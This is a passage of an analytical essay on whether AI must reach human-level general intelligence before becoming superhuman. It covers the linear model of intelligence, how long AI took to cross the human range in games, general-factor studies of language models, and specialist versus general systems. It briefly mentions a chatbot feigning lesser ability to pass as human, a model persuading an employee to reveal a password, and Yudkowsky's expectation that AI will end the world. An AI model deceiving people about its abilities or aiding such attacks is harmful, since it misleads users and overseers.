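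### Which disagreements are about words?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence and that the evidence for this is clear. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute such claims to confusion over the term AGI. They also read Chen and colleagues as saying that language alone can be enough for intelligence. They counter with a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

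Suppose a model can pass a law exam and write a good essay, but cannot remember last week's conversation or make coffee. People could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the model has human-level intelligence. Someone who judges by conversation and written work could say that it does. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which deliberately excludes physical skills, it would lose points for memory but not for the coffee. It would fail Wozniak's test just for being unable to make coffee. This part of the disagreement is about what "human-level intelligence" means, so more experiments on the model would not resolve it.

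Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is also about what "general" means. They would presumably agree that an ordinary adult can learn Polish and that no human could learn to beat the best chess program. Hassabis calls a mind with this range "extremely general", while LeCun and his co-authors call it specialised. They have different comparisons in mind, since human abilities are broad compared with a chess program's but narrow compared with the set of all computable tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when they define a field's goal. That is a fair reason to choose a better goal, but it does not show that Hassabis has any fact about humans wrong.

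Other disagreements are factual. Whether a model can use notes in place of long-term memory depends on how well it does on work that lasts for weeks. How much useful knowledge lies beyond human reach is a harder factual question, since we may not recognise a useful ability until some machine has it. Whether a brain with unlimited time could learn everything computable is also factual in principle, but nobody can run that experiment, and very little about real machines depends on the answer.

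Human intelligence is therefore a defensible standard for measurement. People understand human abilities fairly well, have tests for many of them, and often want to know whether a machine can take over a person's work. Chollet chose this standard for practical reasons like these and said explicitly that very different intelligences could exist and have value. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They say that some important kinds of AI, such as a system that can do all of AI research without human help, could arrive before or after AGI.

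The same standard becomes anthropocentric bias when people assume that it describes all intelligence. Consider a machine that designs effective medicines but cannot follow a film, hold a tune or remember yesterday. It would get a low score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which would correctly show that it is very unlike a well-educated adult. But the score would not show that the machine was not very capable, or that it could not yet surpass humans in anything important. Researchers would have to test the medicines to find out what the machine can do beyond the human range.

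## Must a machine match human general intelligence before it surpasses it?

The usual answer is yes, based on the linear model, which places human-level AGI between narrow AI and superintelligence. A machine that designs excellent medicines but cannot remember what happened yesterday has no clear place in this sequence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the model in several writers besides Bostrom, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that narrow AI would become less narrow as engineers combined more methods. They add that forecasts of an exponential "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on the same assumption, because plotting intelligence as a rising curve requires treating it as a single quantity.

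### A line from mouse to Einstein

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left end, with the two humans close together, and the line continues far to the right. Like Bostrom in his comparison of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, Yudkowsky reasons that human brains are built almost alike. A chimpanzee's brain differs from them much more. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

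People who accept Yudkowsky's drawing sometimes infer that AI will seem to rush past us, since a machine that had caught up with the least intelligent person would be only a small step from Einstein's level. Even on this view, the machine passes through the human level.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, rejects the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single line. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), on his site The Technium, he says that if intelligence were a single quantity, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but no evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it is less capable in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

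His argument does not fully support his conclusion. The weights we give to different abilities affect which of two minds ranks higher only when each is better at something. "Smarter than humans" therefore has a clear meaning for a machine that beats us at every ability, even if there are hundreds, because it ranks higher under any weighting.

Kelly argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything must do each thing worse than a specialist, and he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". However, a general machine only has to beat people, not the best specialised machines. A phone keeps time less accurately than an atomic clock and calculates more slowly than a supercomputer, but it does both better than anyone can unaided.

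Chilson and Schwitzgebel challenge the middle step of the expected sequence, human-like general intelligence. They ask why humans should define general intelligence when apes presumably have it too, "despite being bad at spelling". They also doubt that general intelligence is a single ability. Making sense of a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but they see no obvious reason to count it as the same ability as solving a verbal puzzle.

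Even if intelligence were one thing, as the linear model assumes, a machine that rose steadily up a single scale would at some point have our total ability, but not necessarily our profile of abilities. Similarly, a hiker who reaches a summit must have passed the three-quarter mark, but need not have taken the same path as other hikers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this comparison to show what the model would imply, but they reject the model because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

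### Why a chatbot would have to get worse

Schneider thinks strict AGI is not a necessary stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report her argument that chatbots already surpass us in some ways and would have to be "dumbed down" to count as strict AGI, even if their makers corrected many of their weaknesses.

If a chatbot can summarise a 300-page contract in a minute, reply in a dozen languages and explain the rules of almost any sport, a judge will be able to tell it from an ordinary adult at once, because no ordinary adult can do all this. To pass as one, the chatbot would have to pretend to know less, make arithmetic mistakes and spend all evening on the contract. A company might build such a version to deceive people, but most customers would prefer the one that reads contracts quickly.

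In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that machines might pass many versions of the Turing test while still far from AGI. Yudkowsky replied that they would pass only restricted versions before "the world ends", which he expects AI to cause. He argued that a person trying to convince an AGI that they were also an AGI would need all its abilities as well as their own. If a machine likewise needs all our abilities as well as its own to imitate us perfectly, strict AGI is more likely to come after superhuman ability than before it.

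We instead have Schneider's savant systems. The name alludes to savant syndrome, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find that concept deeply problematic because others have long used it to stereotype them.

### An example with five abilities

Suppose that only five abilities matter and that a typical person scores 100 on each. The table follows an imaginary system over ten years.

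| Ability | Person | System, year 0 | System, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Programming | 100 | 120 | 600 |
| Planning | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| Understanding everyday scenes | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Learning from months of experience | 100 | 10 | 105 |
| **Average** | **100** | **120** | **623** |

In year 0 the system's average score is already above the human average, although it is worse than a person at three of the five abilities and nearly useless at two of them. By year 10 it is better than a person at all five. Its scores are never nearly as even as a person's during those ten years.

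The date at which it reaches "human level" depends on how we score it. If every score rises in a straight line, the answers are:

- by the average, before year 0
- by the middle score of the five, after about 1.7 years, when planning reaches 100
- by the weakest score, after about 9.5 years, when learning reaches 100

When learning reaches 100, calculation is at about 1,900, so the system is very different from a human even when it first matches humans at everything.

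The average also depends on how much credit we give for superhuman scores. A score of 400 makes sense for speed of calculation, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a plan to be four times as good as a person's. The AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues gives no credit beyond full marks for any ability. If we likewise count every score above 100 as 100, the average in year 0 falls from 120 to 56, and it cannot reach 100 until every ability does. This stricter measure suits an employer who wants a machine to take over an entire job, but programming ability matters most for judging whether the machine could break into a bank's computers.

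An invented example can show only that a human profile is not logically necessary. A defender of the profile reading could reply that in real machines the weak abilities hold back the strong ones. A researcher who forgot everything overnight would not get far, however good they were at calculation. The defender may well be right, and engineers would then have to improve the machine's memory before it could surpass us at research. But a human-level memory would not make the machine worse at calculation. A human profile would appear only if all the abilities reached 100 at about the same time, which can no longer happen in chatbots because they are already far beyond us in some respects and behind in others.

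The profile reading is therefore almost certainly false for systems anything like today's, although a faithful simulation of a human brain could start with a human profile.

The single-system reading is unaffected, because the machine in the example is one system that by year 10 is good at everything on the list.

### Does Bostrom require generality?

Commentators disagree about whether Bostrom requires a superintelligence to have general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read his 2014 book as denying that either human-level intelligence or superintelligence requires "general" intelligence. They connect this with his refusal to require human-like thinking, and say he takes no position on how a superintelligence's abilities are structured.

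Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat the same book as a leading statement of the linear model, and the passages they quote feature general intelligence prominently. In one, Bostrom says certain profound issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to "substitute for humans across the board". In another, he assumes that machines will eventually "vastly exceed biology in general intelligence".

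If "general" means broad, these passages count against the reading by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. So does Bostrom's definition, which requires a superintelligence to outperform us in virtually all domains of interest. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that Bostrom does not say what must produce that performance. His 1998 definition also left open how a superintelligence works. A machine with thousands of special skills that together covered every domain, but no all-purpose reasoning faculty, would satisfy both definitions.

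Bostrom does not commit himself to strict AGI either. He writes that a machine might reach "approximate parity" with the human baseline, which describes its overall level, not its pattern of strengths. His text supports the view that a superintelligence must be broad, but not that a machine must first resemble us.

### Tasks that seemed to need general intelligence

Experts have sometimes said that a machine would need general intelligence to master a particular task, and some of these claims have since proved wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and moods. It might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry.

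The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled the passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written when Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone. He pointed out that the program could only produce excellent moves, and could not say what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had just won a match against Deep Blue, which Davis credited to Kasparov's ability to step back from the game and work out where the program was weak. Deep Blue won their 1997 rematch, so this ability did not keep humans ahead for long, but Davis had allowed for that. He maintained that a reasoner capable of abstraction would still be far more creative and adaptable than one without it. That claim about the usefulness of general intelligence is plausible, but Hofstadter's speculation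 about what chess requires was wrong.

Hofstadter later said that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" In the extract that appears in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he complains that it reveals nothing about how people play. This is a good objection if the aim of AI is to understand human thought, but it does not support the claim that a machine must match human general intelligence before surpassing it.

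According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, people considered chess the epitome of intelligence until Deep Blue won. Changing their minds about chess was reasonable, but critics can raise the requirement after every success, as they can for what counts as "real" learning, so a test is fair only if someone names the tasks in advance.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo observed that researchers had solved several "grand challenges" of AI (chess, Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding) with systems much less general than people had expected. He expected the trend to continue until machines were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

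Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He could imagine a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before AI transformed the world. He was much more doubtful that a machine could design molecular machinery at that stage, which he called a different order of problem.

They also disagreed about why narrow systems had done so well. Ngo saw a continuous range from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must begin to understand how they fit together. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that a machine's way of thinking must change sharply before it can handle unfamiliar scientific problems, as human thinking supposedly did after humans diverged from chimpanzees. Ngo doubted that human thinking had changed that sharply, since human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and had relatively little time to diverge.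 He admitted that his position deserved less credit because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's before the GPT models appeared.

The list of solved challenges is also selective. Games have fixed rules, a clear score and unlimited opportunities for practice, which help both machines and the researchers who test them. Running a household has none of these features, and it isn't on Ngo's list because no narrow system can do it. The record shows that people have been poor judges of which tasks need general intelligence, but some tasks may still need it.

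Mathematics is harder to classify. The strongest AI systems of 2026 can solve research-level problems, as Ngo forecast, but most are general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They also write software and will talk about poetry if asked, so in this respect they are closer to the machine Hofstadter imagined than Deep Blue was.

Their results extend the earlier pattern, because AI systems have again become highly skilled without the human mix of strengths and weaknesses. As recently as February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems struggled to interpret everyday scenes reliably. But the results also break the pattern, because these skilled systems can do many different things. That breadth may not have been necessary for the skill, since companies have commercial reasons to build one model for many uses. A better test would be to train a system on mathematics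 alone, with comparable resources, and see whether it does as well.

### How long machines took to pass us

If all humans stand close together on Yudkowsky's line, a machine should need little time to go from a beginner's level to a champion's at these tasks. The research group AI Impacts looked at the history of such tasks, mainly games, in *The range of human intelligence* and found that this was usually false.

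AI Impacts' most detailed case is chess, the subject of *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Human Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best player ever rated. A 1957 program played at about 800, although this figure comes from a book that does not appear to give a source for it. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was a single match and did not prove that it had the higher rating. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902, about 49 years after the beginner-level program.

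The table adds figures from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and AI Impacts' summary of its work on StarCraft. The figures for checkers and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* come from *The range of human intelligence*.

| Task | Stretch of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
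| Checkers | respectable amateur to world class | about 40 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
| *Jeopardy!* | lower champion to better than the world champion | 2 or 3 years |

The last two times are short partly because they cover less of the human range. For *Jeopardy!*, AI Impacts guesses that covering the full range would have taken at least a decade.

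In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander called the evidence "overall very convincing" and looked for ways to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's argument. One possibility is that people vary so much at games because brains did not evolve to play them. But Alexander noted that driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains did evolve to do, and self-driving cars still seemed to him at the time to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

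Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things along the line. Yudkowsky's distances are between brain designs, while AI Impacts measures performance and the years that engineers needed to improve it. As AI Impacts points out, runners have nearly identical bodies, but the worst are much slower than the best. Breaking a random part can easily make a machine worse, but that doesn't show how hard the machine is to improve. Genetic mutations could make some people worse at thinking in much the same way. Engineers could therefore need decades to bring a machine from ordinary human performance to Einstein's, even if his brain was very like anyone else's.

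AI Impacts warns that general intelligence may behave differently from skill at board games. Progress could also become much faster if AI systems begin improving themselves, so these times are a poor basis for predicting how long a future system will stay near human level.

The chess ratings also help to answer a question of Kelly's. He asked what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum of intelligence. By 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above the human record. Under the Elo formula, the human record-holder's expected score against it would be

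1 / (1 + 10^(676/400)) ≈ 0.02,

or about two points in a hundred games. Ratings for people and programs come from separate lists, so this is only a rough estimate. But the gap is large for a game that people had studied for centuries, and there is no obvious reason to think that they are closer to the limit in younger fields.

Machines reached world class in checkers in 1994 and became superhuman at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017. There was no single date when they became "human-level". Long before 2017, chess programs could match any grandmaster, while the best Go programs still lost to professionals.

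### One domain at a time

If AI abilities pass the human level one by one, a dangerous ability may pass it long before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. Schneider warns that people may be caught off guard if they expect an AI that acts just like us to appear before superintelligence does.

In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. That same month, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the successors to Chollet's puzzles, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A law that applied only to AGI might not have covered Astra, depending on how it defined the term, even though the model could attack computer systems either way.

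Governments and companies therefore have good reason to set separate limits for separate dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But separate limits can miss dangers that arise when abilities are combined. A model just below the limit for hacking might also be very persuasive, and an attacker could use it to talk an employee into revealing a password that the model could not have stolen by hacking. Testers would therefore also need to give the model whole tasks that require both abilities.

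## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together or separately?

Separate limits for hacking and persuasion make most sense if a model can become good at one without the other. If AI abilities usually rise together, a company that improves a model's programming will tend to improve its mathematics and persuasion too. Superhuman specialists might then exist only briefly before broadly superhuman systems. If abilities rise separately, developers have to work on each one, and a system could remain far better than humans in one field and useless in the others until someone funded work on them.

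To test whether the abilities of AI systems rise together, researchers have borrowed a method from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained this. The statistical pattern behind his idea is called a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

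### Finding a general factor

Researchers start with a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each test. They rescale every column so its scores have an average of 0 and a variance, or spread, of 1. Then they calculate the correlation r between each pair of columns, which is 1 if the scores on the two tests rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Finally, they find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If it gives every test a positive weight and accounts for far more variation than any other component, it is a candidate for a general factor.

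In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same positive correlation. With p tests the total variance is p, because each test contributes 1. The first component weights all the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + (p − 1)r, so its share of the total is

share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 73 per cent of the variance, and each of the other nine accounts for 3 per cent. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 10 per cent. Human scores fall between these two cases. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, which gives the first component a share of roughly 50 to 55 per cent for ten tests.

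Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, and not simply the number of abilities. A group of models can therefore show a strong general factor even if each model is much better at some tasks than others, as long as the models are uneven in the same way. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics, and 30, 20 and 10 in understanding photographs. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, so a single dimension explains all the differences between the models, yet each model scores 60 points higher in mathematics.

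### One factor or several?

By 2023 there were enough language models for this kind of analysis. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied it to 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a few principal components to predict how models would do on new tasks.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public website, but many were slightly altered copies of one another, so they kept 591 that were more clearly distinct. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of about 0.73, and they found strong evidence of a general factor. They left open whether this factor reflects intelligence or achievement, a distinction close to Chollet's between learning efficiently and already having a skill.

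More recent studies also find a dominant first factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from July 2026. The table shows how much of the variation the first factor or component accounts for.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (share as reported by Krakauer) | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
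| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These results are not fully independent, since Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis. Some models also appear more than once among Zhu's 96 entries, with different settings.

The choice of tests also matters. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that places the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. The index predicts most individual scores well, but the method assumes a single dimension, so it cannot prove that there is only one. When Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the underlying data without this assumption, the first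 component accounted for only about half the variation. The tests included video, games and operating a computer, and this greater variety probably explains much of the difference from the other studies.

The number of factors researchers find also depends on their rules for counting them. Zhu mentions a study that found eight in the scores of 60 models, while a standard rule gave Zhu just one. Zhu therefore tried a more practical approach, hiding the scores on one test and predicting them from the other eleven. For four tests of paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors did worse than the simple average when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.

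A single score summarizes the differences between these models well, but not completely. The tests of professional work did not form a separate factor under Zhu's rule. They correlated almost as strongly with academic tests as with one another, which is some evidence that skill at exams and skill at job-like tasks have risen together.

### Newer and larger models

Two abilities can seem closely linked just because newer models are better at both. The table shows four imaginary models.

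| Model | Year | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 70 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 70 |

In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at medicine, but across all four models the correlation between the two abilities is 0.72. Epoch AI warns that tests used over many years show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

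Krakauer removed the effect of release date by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its date. The average correlation between five tests was then 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A similar adjustment by Zhu reduced the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

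Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 language and reasoning tasks and found that the dominant factor was partly a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that accounted for size, two large factors replaced the dominant one. Accounting for size may not explain that change, however, because a version that ignored size and only changed the scale of the scores gave almost the same two factors.

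Abilities therefore remain linked even among models of similar age or size. Adjusting for age or size helps establish whether the link is only a result of general progress. But it also removes some of what we want to know, since a rise in every ability from one year to the next is what "rising together" means.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has recently weakened. On four tests, its share was 92 per cent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length became common. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Some of the tests had also become too easy to separate the best models, and correlations fall when scores hardly differ.

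After subtracting the first component from each model's scores, he finds that seven of the ten correlations between tests are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a further sign of specialisation, but the average is almost exactly what the arithmetic requires. The component weights the five tests nearly equally, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, whether or not models specialise. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there may be smaller groups of related abilities beneath the general factor.

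### Uneven models

Even GPT-6 Astra has uneven results. In September it scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In OpenAI's own table of results, it scored 57.2 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent on the same exam.

The gap between Astra's own two scores is weak evidence, because the tests may differ in difficulty. The comparison with Claude is more useful. Astra had a nearly perfect score in advanced mathematics but scored 7.8 points lower than Claude on a wider range of questions. Companies do not always test models under the same conditions, though, so this gap may partly reflect how OpenAI ran the test.

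Haznitrama and colleagues found larger differences by adapting tests that psychologists use to isolate particular human abilities. In one, a player searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes that cannot contain one. The AI models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they did not have to remember them. In one version of the test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.989 with pictures and a written description, even though the description added no information about where the tokens could be.

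Eleven people also took the test. When they had to remember their moves, they scored 0.963 on an easy picture version and 0.878 on a hard one. With a record to consult, they scored about 0.98. The people mainly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information already in front of them. The group was small and the models date from 2025, so the exact gap is out of date, but the results show that a model can have every fact it needs for a task and still fail because of how those facts are presented.

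The same study found that models' scores on picture puzzles had almost no correlation with their average scores on standard tests (0.09). The study's three adapted tests combined had a correlation of 0.86 with that average. Neither figure is precise, because each comparison included at most ten models. But the low correlation suggests that the general factor is partly a product of which tests researchers choose, and these mostly use text.

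### What could link unrelated abilities?

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what the human general factor means. Some believe it reflects a real cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. In support of this view, general scores from very different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and they help predict how well people do at work and in education.

Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation in 1916. He suggested that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them. Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses 50 chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, close to the average for tests given to people. The averages of two separate sets of 20 tests would correlate at about 0.95. Sets of tests can therefore agree closely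 without any general ability.

Abilities may also help one another grow. For example, a child who reads more learns more words, which makes reading easier. Krakauer notes that such theories accept the general factor as a summary of test scores but deny that it is a single capacity causing them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that people have various specific intellectual abilities rather than one all-purpose mechanism.

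All of these explanations have counterparts in AI, and others apply to language models in particular. The models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The companies with the most computing power can improve everything at once. Developers also know which tests their customers will look at, and they work on those.

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers improve each one separately. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

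Models scored high on the second component in Epoch AI's data if they were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, though the component was only on the edge of statistical significance.

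If money became scarce, a developer in a deep world could drop most of its specialised projects and still expect broad improvement, whereas in a contingent world progress would slow in every field that lost its funding. Companies now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, and Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent view than Claudiness is. But such training may also improve performance well beyond the industry concerned.

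The choice of models also affects the result. These studies cover language models, nearly all of them built for many uses, and leave out specialised systems such as Stockfish and AlphaFold. Suppose a table contained only ten specialists, each with full marks on its own test and zero on the other nine. The correlation between any two tests would be −0.11, and there would be no general factor. The general factor in language models therefore describes the systems companies have chosen to build, and it cannot show that a superhuman specialist must also be good at other things.

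### Transfer and interference

Researchers can test more directly whether abilities are linked by training a system on one task and measuring how its performance on another changes. An improvement is called transfer, and a decline is called negative transfer.

Early language models gave striking evidence of transfer between tasks. According to Epoch AI, training on largely unselected web text allowed them to beat specialised programs at many language tasks. This makes sense because the tasks overlap. Summarising a letter and translating it, for example, both require working out what it means.

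Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and two tasks may require opposite adjustments. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on the first task and (w + 1)² on the second. A network that does only the first task has no error when w is 1, and a network that does only the second has none when w is −1. A network that does both tasks does best overall when w is 0, where its error on each is 1.

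A second parameter would solve the problem, because the network could then use one for each task. Negative transfer is therefore a greater risk for a small network than for a large one with spare capacity. Some large models also send different inputs to different groups of parameters.

Goldfeder and colleagues treat this arrangement as support for their position because the model specialises internally. They predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at proteins "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception weakens the prediction considerably, because if any general model that matches a specialist must have specialised internally, no such model could count as evidence against it. For someone who wants to know whether a single broad system can be superhuman in many fields, it makes little difference how the system divides up its parameters.

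Their better argument is about resources. When a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, whatever goes to laundry is not available for proteins. They accept that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field, but they argue that a system may need less and less built-in knowledge about proteins and still benefit from concentrating on them.

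But in practice, industries can pool their budgets. If 20 industries can each afford £50 million for an AI model, they could fund 20 separate specialists or one shared model with a budget of £1 billion. Much of the shared model's training could be irrelevant to any one industry, and it could still be better than the specialist in every industry, provided that enough of what it learned was useful to all of them. Translation and legal research would gain much more from a shared model than weather forecasting would, because both depend on understanding language.

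### Contests between specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist system is AlphaFold. DeepMind designed its architecture and training to predict the shapes of proteins, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods, which were also specialised. AlphaFold's success shows that a system doesn't need broad abilities to be superhuman in this field, but it doesn't show that a general system with the same resources would have done worse.

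In mathematics, language models quickly overtook more specialised systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof worked in a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and people first had to translate the problems into it. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary English within the students' time limit, enough for gold.

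This was only partly a victory for breadth, because AlphaProof itself started from a language model and the winning models of 2025 had extra training in mathematical reasoning. Mathematics also suits general models unusually well, because people have written down so much of it. But within a year, a system no longer had to be confined to formal mathematics to do well in the field.

In 2023 Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model trained on a mixture of financial documents and general text. GPT-4, which was not designed for finance, soon did better on several financial tasks, including answering questions about company reports. This shows that a specialised model can lose its advantage when a general model's training budget is large enough and the specialised material is mostly ordinary language. It does not show that general training is better for the same money, because GPT-4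 almost certainly cost far more to train.

In 2026, specialist AI systems still have a clear advantage over general ones in some fields. Chess and protein structure prediction are probably the best examples. There seem to be three main reasons.

- *Type of data.* A protein is a chain of molecules folded in space, and written descriptions leave out most of what a system needs to predict its shape. AlphaFold learned directly from known sequences and structures.
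- *Automatic checking.* A chess program can learn entirely by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The same kind of checking also helps general models in mathematics and programming, so it favours specialists only where a system can learn the whole task this way.
- *Cost.* A good chess program runs on a phone. A programmer who wants the next few words of code needs them almost instantly, and a small model may be able to supply them faster and more cheaply than a large one. Epoch AI mentions Cursor's Tab, which completes code, as a prominent specialised model.

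A general model can also use a specialist as a tool, so which of the two is better matters less to someone who only wants the answer. But the specialist's ability does not depend on the general model. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, would play just as well if chatbots did not exist.

How long specialised AI systems stay ahead of general ones varies widely. General language models overtook a specialised formal system in olympiad mathematics within a year. Dedicated chess programs have been superhuman since 2006, and twenty years later the best players are still programs that only play chess.

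## How could superhuman capability be assembled from separate improvements?

A chess program that nobody can beat is of no use in medicine. To surpass people in a field that large, specialised systems would together have to cover a great many tasks and pass work to one another. Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) describes how this might happen.

### Services that build services

In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a letter and transcribing recorded speech are both services. Each task ends when the client gets the result.

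Large services use smaller ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, needs separate components for recognising speech, interpreting it, seeing the road and planning a route. Drexler emphasises that engineers build such systems by joining components rather than dividing up an all-purpose mind.

One of the services develops new services. Suppose a coffee company wants a program that grades beans from photographs, but none exists. A development service could ask the company what counts as a good bean, collect examples, train a network on them, test it and deliver it. The collection of services can then do something it could not do before, although the development service has not changed.

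Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a collection of services is generally intelligent if it can keep adding services of every kind, even if no single service can do much. He says the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is in effect the "G" in AGI. Such a collection might do theoretical physics and biomedical research, design spacecraft and automate the development of the next AI systems. Most people would call this advanced AI, but the definition does not show that anyone could build it without including a broadly capable system.

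### Matching tasks to services

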